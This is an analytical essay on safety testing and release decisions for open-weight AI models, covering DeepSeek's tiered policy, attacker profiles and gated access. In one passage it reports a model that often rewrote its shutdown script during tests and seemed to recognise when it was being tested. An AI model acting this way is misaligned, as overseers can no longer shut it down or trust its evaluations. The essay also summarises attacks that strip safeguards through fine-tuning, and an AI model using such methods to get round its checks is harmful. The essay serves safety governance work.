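The gpt-oss team assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend. If every developer had to test against such an attacker, few universities would publish a model again. Zhang's scheme offers a way to scale the effort by describing an attacker with six attributes, each with four or five levels, for a total of 29 levels.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | What it changes in a test |
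|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Invents new methods | Whether to go beyond prompts to fine-tuning |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Mastery of the field | Which steps the tester can fill in for the model |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more | One session, or many sessions by a team |
| Operational infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large permanent facilities | The software and equipment in the test |
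| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The budget for computing and attempts |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | How long the test runs |

Zhang describes two attackers who call for different tests, a difference that labelling both "moderately capable" would hide. One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000, and is willing to spend months on a plan. The student already knows the biology, so the test should measure whether the model helps with planning, and the human participants should be trained biologists. The other is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, a week to act and little knowledge of its target. For this group, the test should measure how well the model fills gaps in knowledge over several sessions.

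The levels are easy to misapply. Zhang gives the student a technical level for people who run their own copy of a model, but describes the student as having little experience beyond consumer chat services. A standard that uses these codes should also ask for a description in words.

Most developers are much vaguer than this. In April 2026, Zhang surveyed the twelve leading developers that had published safety policies. Magic, an American AI company, gave an unusually precise description of the attacker: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used phrases such as "well-resourced", and several described no attacker at all. Zhang wants developers to commit to an attacker profile before they test, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient one after seeing the scores.

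Real attackers are often poor. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. A million-dollar fine-tuning test can still be relevant to such attackers, because they can download a model whose safeguards somebody richer has already removed.

A standard could deal with this by using two profiles for each danger: the most capable person likely to modify the model and share it, and the person likely to use the result. The modifier's budget would set how much fine-tuning the tester does, and the user's knowledge, equipment and time would set the conditions for the rest of the test. The two profiles would also cover the start-up that METR had to leave out, whose modified model could be used by people the start-up never had in mind.

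### What smaller developers can afford

A single attack can be very cheap. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The expense comes from running many attacks, which is necessary because the result depends on the data, the method and settings such as the size of each training step. The long fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 34 chip-hours on a fairly small model. Repeating it with every combination of three datasets, three settings and four methods would take 36 runs and about 1,200 chip-hours. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token, about six times as many as that model, so the same 36 runs would take about six times as much computing. Specialists add to the cost. For just one of its biology tests, OpenAI had 12 people with doctorates answer the questions to provide a human baseline.

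Small developers have some advantages, however. Most of the biology gain in the gpt-oss study came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and developers can do both without a team of virologists. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones, and they recommend simplified testing for models well below the frontier. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in capability and risk that one set of tests for all of them would make little sense.

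Using a shared test suite is the easiest way to avoid building tests from scratch. *TamperBench* includes several kinds of fine-tuning as well as attacks on a model's internal activity. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, compares a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards, but supports only two ways of removing them and uses deliberately small datasets. Casper and colleagues find that no suite yet covers the full range of modifications, and warn that weak common tests could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that pass them. A suite is therefore a reasonable minimum, because a failure is informative even though a pass shows mainly that the obvious attacks didn't work.

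Public institutes have expertise and private tests that a university lacks. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But institutes can test only a limited number of models and have good reason to concentrate on the strongest. They can also be late, as when AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro only after the weights were public. Results published after release still help defenders and give the next developer a reference model, but an institute can inform the decision to release a model only if it gets the model beforehand.

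The remaining option is to rely on results for a similar model. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss rather than the exact one it released. Similar size or architecture is not enough, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was built from Kimi K3 but is far better at hacking. The list of changes that Tse and colleagues use to trigger retesting would be a better guide. A developer could reuse old results unless something on the list had changed materially.

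A good worst-case test of the original model reduces the testing needed downstream. If the first developer has already spent a million dollars trying to make a model dangerous, a university that fine-tunes it on Swahili newspapers almost certainly stays within the range tested and should need only a few cheap checks. A company that retrains it heavily on biology or security data goes outside that range and should have to test it again. For outside researchers, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on open-weight models, which is a twentieth of the cost of a million-dollar test but would pay for many cheap attacks.

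## Deciding whether the weights may be released

To decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish, a developer needs a rule for interpreting test scores as well as the scores themselves. Under a *relative* rule, the developer compares the release with what people can already do using existing models and other technology. Under an *absolute* rule, the developer sets a level of danger that no release may reach, whatever else is available.

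The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a new model could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network, and people can already download another model that does this equally well. A relative rule would allow the release because it changes little, while an absolute rule could forbid it.

### The case for marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued for the relative approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and Tse and colleagues use it in their own method. If a model only has abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere, publishing it adds very little risk. Withholding it would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool, while criminals would use the alternative.

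Thinking about marginal risk also forces people to be specific. A model that explains how to grow bacteria is less alarming if textbooks already explain it. However, Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available, so a relative rule often lacks the evidence it needs.

A relative rule also works better when tests are imperfect. Nobody knows exactly which score on a hacking test means a model is too dangerous. But if two models take the same test under the same conditions, flaws that affect both equally largely cancel out, and the tester can see which model is stronger. Random error doesn't cancel. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so an apparent gain of 4 points could easily be chance.

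The answer also depends on which existing model the new one is compared with. The strongest open-weight model shows roughly what a criminal can already run unobserved. The strongest closed model is usually more capable, but its provider can screen requests and close accounts, so criminals can't use all of that capability freely. A developer who treats it as "already available" will underestimate how much publishing the weights would add to what criminals can do.

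The main objection to relative rules is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. Tse and colleagues cite this objection from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and therefore want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend has changed the level at which release is acceptable.

### DeepSeek's policy

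On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing "systemic risk" and said it would keep releasing open-weight models. DeepSeek assesses hosting and weight release separately, so approval to offer a model through its website or API doesn't include approval to release the weights.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how the company will sort its own unreleased models into three tiers. The assessment covers four risk domains:

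- *cyberattacks*
- *chemical and biological risks*
- *harmful manipulation*, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- *loss of control*, including models that copy or improve themselves, or that people can't reliably steer or shut down

In each domain, DeepSeek compares the candidate model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with leading closed models available through an API. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that the company sets a separate tier for each domain instead of using an overall benchmark ranking. An overall ranking could miss a model that is mediocre on average but the most dangerous one available in a single domain.

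| Tier | The candidate's capability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment under standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Complete a red-line analysis, put risk mitigations in place, test without hosted safeguards, consider a phased rollout, and get the ethics committee's approval |
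| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Withhold the weights unless a red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin and the company records it in writing; the ethics committee must also approve |

A *red line* is an outcome the company considers unacceptable. The red-line analysis estimates how close the model would come to that outcome with mitigations in place, and the remaining distance is the safety margin. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the policy refers to red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A single L3 domain puts the whole release under the strictest conditions.

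The table lists testing without hosted safeguards under L2, but 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish, including L1 models, must take these tests in all four domains. Removing hosted safeguards is only one step of a worst-case test.

DeepSeek distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. As 刘 explains, a model that can deceive people differs from one that is also inclined to. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists separate evaluations of capabilities, tendencies and how well the mitigations work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

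DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases. Future model cards must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish.

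Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, compares an updated V4 Pro with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. In every domain tested, the updated model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight model and the best closed model. By that comparison, it would fall in tier L1 in all of those domains.

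The same model often rewrote its shutdown script in tests without filters. Because the tiers compare capabilities, that tendency would not raise its tier, and the ordinary L1 safety assessment would have to catch it. Concordia AI urges caution about the shutdown result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The model's safeguards were also weak against attackers who adapted their prompts to get around them, with safety scores falling by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

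### Red lines, yellow lines and the safety margin

DeepSeek's red-line analysis needs some way to decide how much margin is enough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company behind GLM, is the most detailed attempt so far. Tse and colleagues limit it to models near the frontier in a dangerous domain, so that smaller projects don't face the same burden. It has six stages:

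1. *Risk identification:* describe how releasing the weights could lead to misuse or accidents.
2. *Risk thresholds:* decide what would be unacceptable and which warning signs come before it.
3. *Risk analysis:* test for those warning signs before development, before release and, as far as possible, afterwards.
4. *Risk evaluation:* place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. *Risk mitigation:* reduce the risk and evaluate the model again.
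6. *Risk governance:* assign responsibility within the company and among the people who host or adapt the model.

Unlike DeepSeek, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the first stage, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights raises this risk more than hosting the same model does. They would add it if such evidence appeared. They still keep a red line for loss of control, and they take this and the red lines for the other domains from Framework 2.0.

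Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and *yellow lines* are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safeguards. Framework 2.0 often assumes that the developer still controls how people use the model. Publishing the weights removes that control, so Tse and colleagues want a developer to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They use four dimensions to judge how much lower:

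- *Deployment environment* means where, how and under what oversight people run the model. Anyone can put downloaded weights into a hospital system or a private project without telling the developer.
- *Threat source* means whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Potential misusers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's.
- *Enabling capability* means what the model could do for the best-equipped misuser after fine-tuning. The most important abilities are bottlenecks, without which an attack would fail.
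- *Societal resilience* means how well society can prevent harm or recover from it, for example by patching software or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three factors determine how much danger the release creates, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four factors together instead of setting a pass mark for each.

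If a standard takes resilience into account, the level of capability it accepts can change. If every DNA supplier began screening its orders properly, a given amount of biological help from a model would be less dangerous, and a standard could reasonably allow more of it. That is a better reason to raise a limit than a rival having just published something more dangerous. Open weights can also improve resilience because defenders get the model too, but this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

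These judgements place a model in a zone, which determines how it may be released. A developer can fully release a green-zone model, provided the risk is also broadly acceptable for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm. A yellow-zone model needs more mitigation and either restricted or staged access. A red-zone model stays unreleased until a new evaluation moves it out of that zone. A developer that discovers after publication that a model belonged in the red zone can't withdraw the weights, so hosting sites and defenders have to limit the damage.

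Publishing weights causes the most trouble in the yellow zone. Framework 2.0 relies on hosted safeguards there, so a developer that publishes the weights has to depend on what it did during training. Tse and colleagues cite discouraging results for methods applied late. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading unlearning methods, and attackers can prompt a safety-trained model to write the harmful examples they need to retrain it.

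After release, sites that distribute models could verify who downloads them, and researchers could trace modified copies back to the original. These measures make anonymous misuse harder, but a determined person can get around them. When a developer calculates its safety margin, it should count only the mitigations that withstood its own attempts to break them. If it couldn't test a mitigation thoroughly, it should widen its estimate of the remaining risk.

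### Sorting a model into tiers

All the scores, limits and errors in this example are invented. Each score, from 0 to 100, measures a model's dangerous capability in one domain under a worst-case test. The reference score for each domain can come from a different model.

| Domain | Candidate | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 70 | L2 |
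| Chemical and biological risks | 45 | 52 | 66 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 57 | 65 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 41 | 55 | L1 |

The candidate averages 50.75, slightly below the open-weight average of 52. An overall ranking would make it look unremarkable, although it is better at manipulation than every model in the comparison.

Under DeepSeek's policy, the manipulation score makes this an L3 release. Suppose the company's experts put the red line at 80 in every domain and want a margin of at least 10 points for open weights, which gives a limit of 70. The candidate's highest score is 66, so the company can document a sufficient margin. It can publish the weights if the mitigations are in place and the ethics committee approves.

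A 10-point margin could run out quickly. If the test can be wrong by 3 points and better tools later add another 6, a model that scored 70 could turn out to be capable of scoring 79, leaving only one point for any attack the testers had not thought of.

### How a relative rule drifts

Suppose developers follow only a relative rule, under which anyone may publish a model that scores no more than 5 points above the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks. The first reference model scores 58, as in the example above, and each release becomes the next reference model. The last column shows what happens if developers must also stay within the limit of 70. These scores are also invented.

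| Release | Candidate's score | Reference under the relative rule | Increase | Relative rule alone | With a limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 58 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 2 | 67 | 62 | 5 | Publish | Publish |
| 3 | 71 | 67 | 4 | Publish | Withhold |
| 4 | 76 | 71 | 5 | Publish | Withhold |
| 5 | 80 | 76 | 4 | Publish | Withhold |
| 6 | 85 | 80 | 5 | Publish | Withhold |

Release 5 reaches the red line without anyone breaking the relative rule. By release 6, the strongest open-weight model is 27 points above the starting level, more than five times the increase allowed in a single step. With the limit, the strongest open-weight model stays at 67 until a developer produces a candidate between 67 and 70 or someone has good evidence for changing the limit.

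A smaller allowance only delays this. If the reference model starts at R and each release may add d points, then after n releases the strongest model can score as much as

R + n × d

Reaching a red line at L takes (L − R) / d releases, rounded up. Here, (80 − 58) / 5 = 4.4, so the fifth release can reach it. Halving the allowance to 2.5 points gives 8.8, so the earliest release that can reach it is the ninth.

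The rule is also easy to game. If the reference is 58, a developer can't directly publish a model that scores 67, because the increase is 9 points. But it can publish a weaker version that scores 62, wait a week, and then publish the full model, which now counts as an increase of 5 points.

One remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed, dated reference model as well as with the latest one. If no model may score more than 12 points above the original 58, the limit is the same 70. The advantage of a fixed reference model is that testers can rerun it when they replace an outdated test, though they would still need to decide how large a difference is acceptable on the new scale.

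### Where DeepSeek's tiers can move

DeepSeek's policy is less prone to drift than the rule in the example. A DeepSeek release can raise the open-weight ceiling in a domain only if it is at least L2 there, and a release at that level needs a red-line analysis. But both reference models also change when other companies release models. The table shows what would happen to one model with an invented cyberattack score of 71.

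| Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier of the model that scores 71 |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 70 | L3 |
| 67 | 80 | L2 |
| 73 | 80 | L1 |

The candidate model is equally capable in all three cases and always exceeds the limit of 70. In the L3 case, the company can't show the required safety margin and has to withhold the weights. Once a better closed model comes out, the candidate drops to L2. It still needs a red-line analysis, but only L3 explicitly requires a safety margin. If another company then publishes weights that score 73, the candidate becomes L1 and can go through standard procedures without the ethics committee's approval.

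The last case could easily occur. V4 Pro was below the best open-weight model in every domain that Concordia AI tested, so DeepSeek's next model could be more dangerous than V4 Pro and still count as L1. The L1 safety assessment might still prevent its release. A standard could make this safeguard more reliable by requiring a red-line analysis for any model that crosses a yellow line, whatever its tier.

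Supporters of marginal risk reasonably reply that if anyone can download a model that scores 73, withholding one that scores 71 gives up its benefits and barely inconveniences an attacker. This argument is strong for a single company, although the lower-scoring model might still add some danger if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

The argument that developers may match whatever is already public is much weaker when applied to a common standard, because the least careful developer would then set the level for everyone. A shared limit is meant to prevent the first dangerous release, and a general exemption for models that match that release would reward developers for waiting until somebody else broke the limit. A standard could allow exceptions after such a breach, but someone other than the developer should approve them.

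Marginal risk is more useful below the limit, where it can determine how much scrutiny a release needs. Tse and colleagues already use it this way, asking for the most intensive testing and an outside audit when a model exceeds the closed frontier, standardised tests when it matches the frontier, and simpler checks when it is well below.

### Expert judgement and fixed numbers

The decision is less tidy than the invented example suggests. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not set fixed numerical limits. By contrast, the European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of company safety policies, requires "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and an explanation of how they guide the company's decisions.

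Expert judgement has advantages over a fixed benchmark score. A red line describes a real-world outcome, such as a successful attack, which no benchmark measures directly. A fixed score can also become meaningless when developers train on similar questions or when better tools raise every model's results. Experts can account for these changes without waiting for a revised standard.

Even DeepSeek's comparisons need judgement. OpenAI's modified gpt-oss narrowly beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests. If o3 had been the leading closed model, a strict reviewer could have called gpt-oss L3 because it reached o3's level on one test, while a lenient reviewer could have averaged the four tests and called it L2. The policy sets different conditions for L2 and L3, so the choice affects whether the company must prove a safety margin.

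A developer with unrestricted judgement can decide what counts after seeing the results. A standard could limit this by requiring the developer to choose its tests, the method for combining their results and a trigger score in advance. If a model scored above the trigger, the developer would withhold the weights by default. Experts could still decide to withhold the weights of a lower-scoring model if they noticed something the tests had missed, but they would have to explain in writing why they wanted to release a model that scored above the trigger. Even an imprecise trigger would be useful, because it would prevent a worrying result from passing without an explanation.

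### Companies that judge their own releases

DeepSeek will keep an internal record of the safety margin for an L3 release but hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. Outsiders will see the statement in the model card but may not be able to tell whether the margin was large or the committee barely agreed that there was one. Companies that want to use the weights in high-risk settings may have to repeat much of the testing themselves.

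A company has good reasons to keep part of its analysis secret. A detailed account of how a model nearly crossed a biological red line could show someone who wants to misuse it where to start. But the company can publish how far the model stayed below the line, how uncertain that estimate is and what kinds of attack it tried, without including the dangerous material. An outside reviewer could check the rest.

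DeepSeek separates evaluators from release managers, which should make it harder for a product team to alter an inconvenient result. The ethics committee is less independent because it includes people from product and operations, who may have commercial reasons to want a release, and it brings in outsiders only when it thinks they are needed. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly follow their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek announced this policy only days ago, so it has no record yet of turning down a profitable release because of it.

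The evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a useful but imperfect example of outside review. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that didn't depend on the outcome. These terms are sensible, but they don't remove every conflict of interest, because DeepSeek was the client and Concordia AI co-wrote the framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek uses.

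A more serious limitation is that Concordia AI tested the model only through an API. It could compare the model with and without hosted safeguards, but it couldn't edit the weights or examine the model's internal activity. Tse and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the V4 Pro evaluation, say that auditors of open-weight models need full access to both. A standard should require the company to give an outside reviewer that access, along with its red-line analysis, before releasing the weights. The reviewer could then try to push the model past the red line while the company could still withhold the weights.

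## Choosing between full download and narrower access

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still share the model in other ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places five years of releases on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted use, API access, download, and fully open. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control.

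Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes when people get access, while the other levels describe what they get. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that can apply to a hosted service or a download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale and adds hosted fine-tuning, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example.

### What the provider still controls

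| Form of access | What the provider can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Requests and answers, unless it has promised not to look | The model, its filters and its hidden instructions | Any account, or the whole model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training examples as well as requests | The base model and the limits on training | Accounts, the base model and customers' fine-tuned versions |
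| Deeper access for vetted researchers | Work done on its own computers | Each researcher's permissions | A researcher's access |
| Gated download | Who downloaded the weights | Future versions only | Permission to use the weights, but not the copies |
| Open weights | Download counts at most | Future versions only | Its own copy |
| Full release | Download counts at most | Future versions only | Its own copy of the weights, data and code |

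Developers lose the most control when they move from deeper research access to gated download, because users then have their own copy of the model file. Also publishing the data and code gives up little further control over the model, though it may help other developers train their own.

Hosted fine-tuning can accidentally give away a model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab says in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models on their own data with a few lines of code. A fully fine-tuned checkpoint is the whole model with slightly different weights, so a customer who can download one effectively has the original weights. An adapter, however, is useless without the base model. When the company launched a new model in November, it let customers fine-tune it immediately but held back downloads of their checkpoints until it published the weights (*Introducing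 Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where researchers send requests and read the answers, from white-box access to the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers things like training data, logs and versions of the model that don't refuse requests. A researcher could in principle get white-box access by logging in to a secure machine that the provider controls. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places this in the most experimental of its three levels of access, and reported in January that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model. It argues that companies can already provide the level below.

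People may also be unable to afford to run a model that a developer has released. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips alone for running DeepSeek-V3 locally would cost $256,000. At the time, DeepSeek's API charged $1.10 per million output tokens, so the same money would have bought about 230 billion tokens. A cheap hosted service can therefore be much more accessible than free weights for someone who only wants answers.

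### Which purposes survive narrower access

Developers should choose a form of access based on what they hope to achieve by sharing. The table matches the main purposes of open source to the forms of access, assuming people can afford the hardware.

| Purpose | Hosted use | Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted research access | Gated download | Open weights | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Behaviour only | Behaviour, including some modified versions | Most of it, for those admitted | Most of it, for those admitted | Yes, of the model | Yes, including its training |
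| Research on model internals | No | No | Yes, if white-box | Yes, for those admitted | Yes | Yes, including the effects of data |
| Private local use | No | No | No | Yes, for those admitted | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation to neglected languages | Prompts only | Often | Rarely | Yes, for those admitted | Yes | Yes, with the original recipe |
| Competition | Products built on the service | Customised products built on the service | No | If the developer admits rivals | Among hosts and downstream developers | Also among firms that can train models |
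| Spread of power | Very little | Very little | A little, through criticism | A little | Partly | Partly |

**Scrutiny** works fairly well under narrower access when the aim is to find simple faults. OpenAI once offered $20,000 in API credits to people who reported safety problems in ChatGPT, and Seger and colleagues report that it received over 1,500 submissions. Few revealed anything the company's own testers had missed, although they showed which attacks people tried most.

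Hosted models are harder to measure because the provider can change them between tests. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues cite one example in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. Outsiders also can't tell whether an answer came from the model itself or from hidden instructions, a filter or a search tool.

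Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a hosted model is enough to prove that some system can do a task, or to produce solutions that people can check. It could support reliable evaluations only if the provider let users choose an exact version, kept that version available for a reasonable period and gave credible assurances about both. They knew of no provider that met these conditions. A standard could include them at modest cost, which would make much outside research viable without anyone releasing weights.

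**Research on internals** traces how parts of the model produce its behaviour, so it needs access to more than the model's answers. Michaelov and colleagues rule out hosted models for this work, and say that even open weights are sometimes insufficient without the training data or code. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that opening the largest models would add little to this research, because researchers' methods were not yet practical at that size. That judgement needs regular review as the methods improve.

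Some useful information lies between a model's answers and its internals. A doctor using a model for diagnosis would want to know how uncertain its answer is, and most methods for estimating this use the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Asking the model to state a percentage is a poor substitute. But these probabilities also help rivals copy the model through distillation, so a provider might reasonably give them to vetted researchers and withhold them from the public.

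There is good evidence that scientists use open-weight models, but weaker evidence about why. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for those that used a language model in the research. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of papers that used a single family of models chose an open-weight one, as did 87.2% of those that used several. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22.0% of the single-family papers, while the share using Meta's Llama fell. After accounting for other factors, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model.

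Dunivin therefore attributes the growth largely to good Chinese models that happen to be open-weight, and doubts that science is turning towards openness in general. The remaining 56% of single-family papers used closed models, so hosted access evidently suits many scientists. Some of the scientists who used open-weight models may also have run them through someone else's API.

**Private local use** requires a downloadable model. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), by a group of physicists, values local models because no data goes to a company and the same hardware can do other scientific computing. It also warns that open models lag by perhaps six months to a year, and that theorists would be at a disadvantage if their institutions allowed only open models. A gated download would serve these users as well as a public one if their institution were granted access.

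**Neglected languages** are a more promising case for hosted fine-tuning, because a community can supply its own text without owning a data centre. But the community loses its version if the provider retires the base model. The evidence that open weights help these communities is indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite a GitHub report that counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024 and a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which it linked indirectly to open AI tools. The figures don't show how many of those projects needed open weights, or how many served a language that commercial models neglect.

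Narrower access does the most harm to competition and the spread of power. A start-up that builds on a hosted model depends on a supplier that may also be its rival and can raise the price or close the start-up's account. With open weights, several companies can host the same model and compete for customers.

Seger and colleagues argue that this benefit is real but easy to exaggerate. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, whatever others publish. The original developer can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues add that people can benefit from a model without running it. A trusted laboratory could use a dangerous drug-discovery model under supervision and make the resulting medicines widely available, though the laboratory and its overseers would still choose which diseases to work on.

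### Access by permission

Seger and colleagues recommend that developers work out why they want to open-source a model, then look for a less risky way to achieve the same goal. For scrutiny, they suggest outside auditors, professional testers and public rewards for finding faults. Developers could allow new applications through plugins reviewed before launch. Researchers could get a "research API" with more freedom to fine-tune than ordinary customers, or a gated download after checks on their identity, plans and funding. To spread power, they propose citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards and government regulation.

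Researchers who get access at a company's discretion are not independent of that company. Seger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it "independence by permissions". Even if researchers do honest, high-quality work, the developer has already shaped their conclusions by deciding what they could examine. With a new model, researchers may not know which permissions to ask for, and the developer has little reason to tell them where it suspects a problem. If it gets more requests than it can handle, it may also favour people it knows or those whose work helps its business.

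In 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside access still depended on the developer's discretion and often amounted to black-box use of an API. METR had a fairly generous arrangement by comparison when it reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, even though its review was limited to changes that the company could make in 14 business days.

As a remedy, Seger and colleagues proposed an independent body to decide who gets research access and how much. They suggested the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI. For this to work, a standard would have to require developers to follow the body's decisions, publish the grounds for refusing an applicant, and let researchers publish without the company's approval. It should also stop a provider from changing or retiring the model halfway through a study.

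With those rules, vetted access could replace much of what open weights offer to auditors and academic researchers. It would do very little for a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere or a company that wants to compete with its supplier. It also excludes people without an institution behind them, who have done much of the work on open-source software. A developer that chooses narrower access for safety reasons should acknowledge these losses, even if it calls the arrangement "open".

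### How Meta's gate failed

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its four LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan the following month, and copies spread through BitTorrent. Someone also asked Meta on the project's GitHub page to add the link. Meta told the press that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness.

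Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta was "in the worst place of all" because ordinary people still lacked proper access, while any malicious person who wanted the model could get it. Meta's access rules also continued to restrict people who respected them. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make Alpaca but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

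In a letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how many researchers the company had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent a leak. They also asked whether an API or a restricted environment run by Meta would have been enough. They accused Meta of releasing the model without any meaningful risk assessment, though they accepted that full access allows research that closed systems don't. A developer planning a gated download should be able to answer all the senators' questions before it approves anyone.

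Better vetting would have helped only up to a point. Suppose each approved recipient has an independent probability p of leaking the weights, through malice or carelessness. With n recipients, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. The 1% is invented, but the risk rises quickly with the number of recipients for any plausible figure, and one leak is enough to make the model public.

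Seger and colleagues suggest giving each recipient's copy a unique fingerprint, which could help identify the source of a leak and might make recipients more careful, though it can't undo a leak. Solaiman calls gating downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism" but still considers it a useful barrier. That seems fair if a leak would be unfortunate but not dangerous. If a leak would be dangerous, the developer should approve a gated download only if it would be prepared to publish the weights. Developers can also use a gate to tell users about updates, as the Apertus team does.

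### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with different channels for different models. Most models could stay open. A frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, who could download it under security rules. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment where people work with a model without receiving its weights, would allow wider experimentation at lower risk. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then go without them.

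They leave the thresholds to public AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The thresholds could be based on AISI's "safety case", in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety and supports it with evidence and argument. DeepSeek's tiers instead depend on how a candidate model compares with other companies' models.

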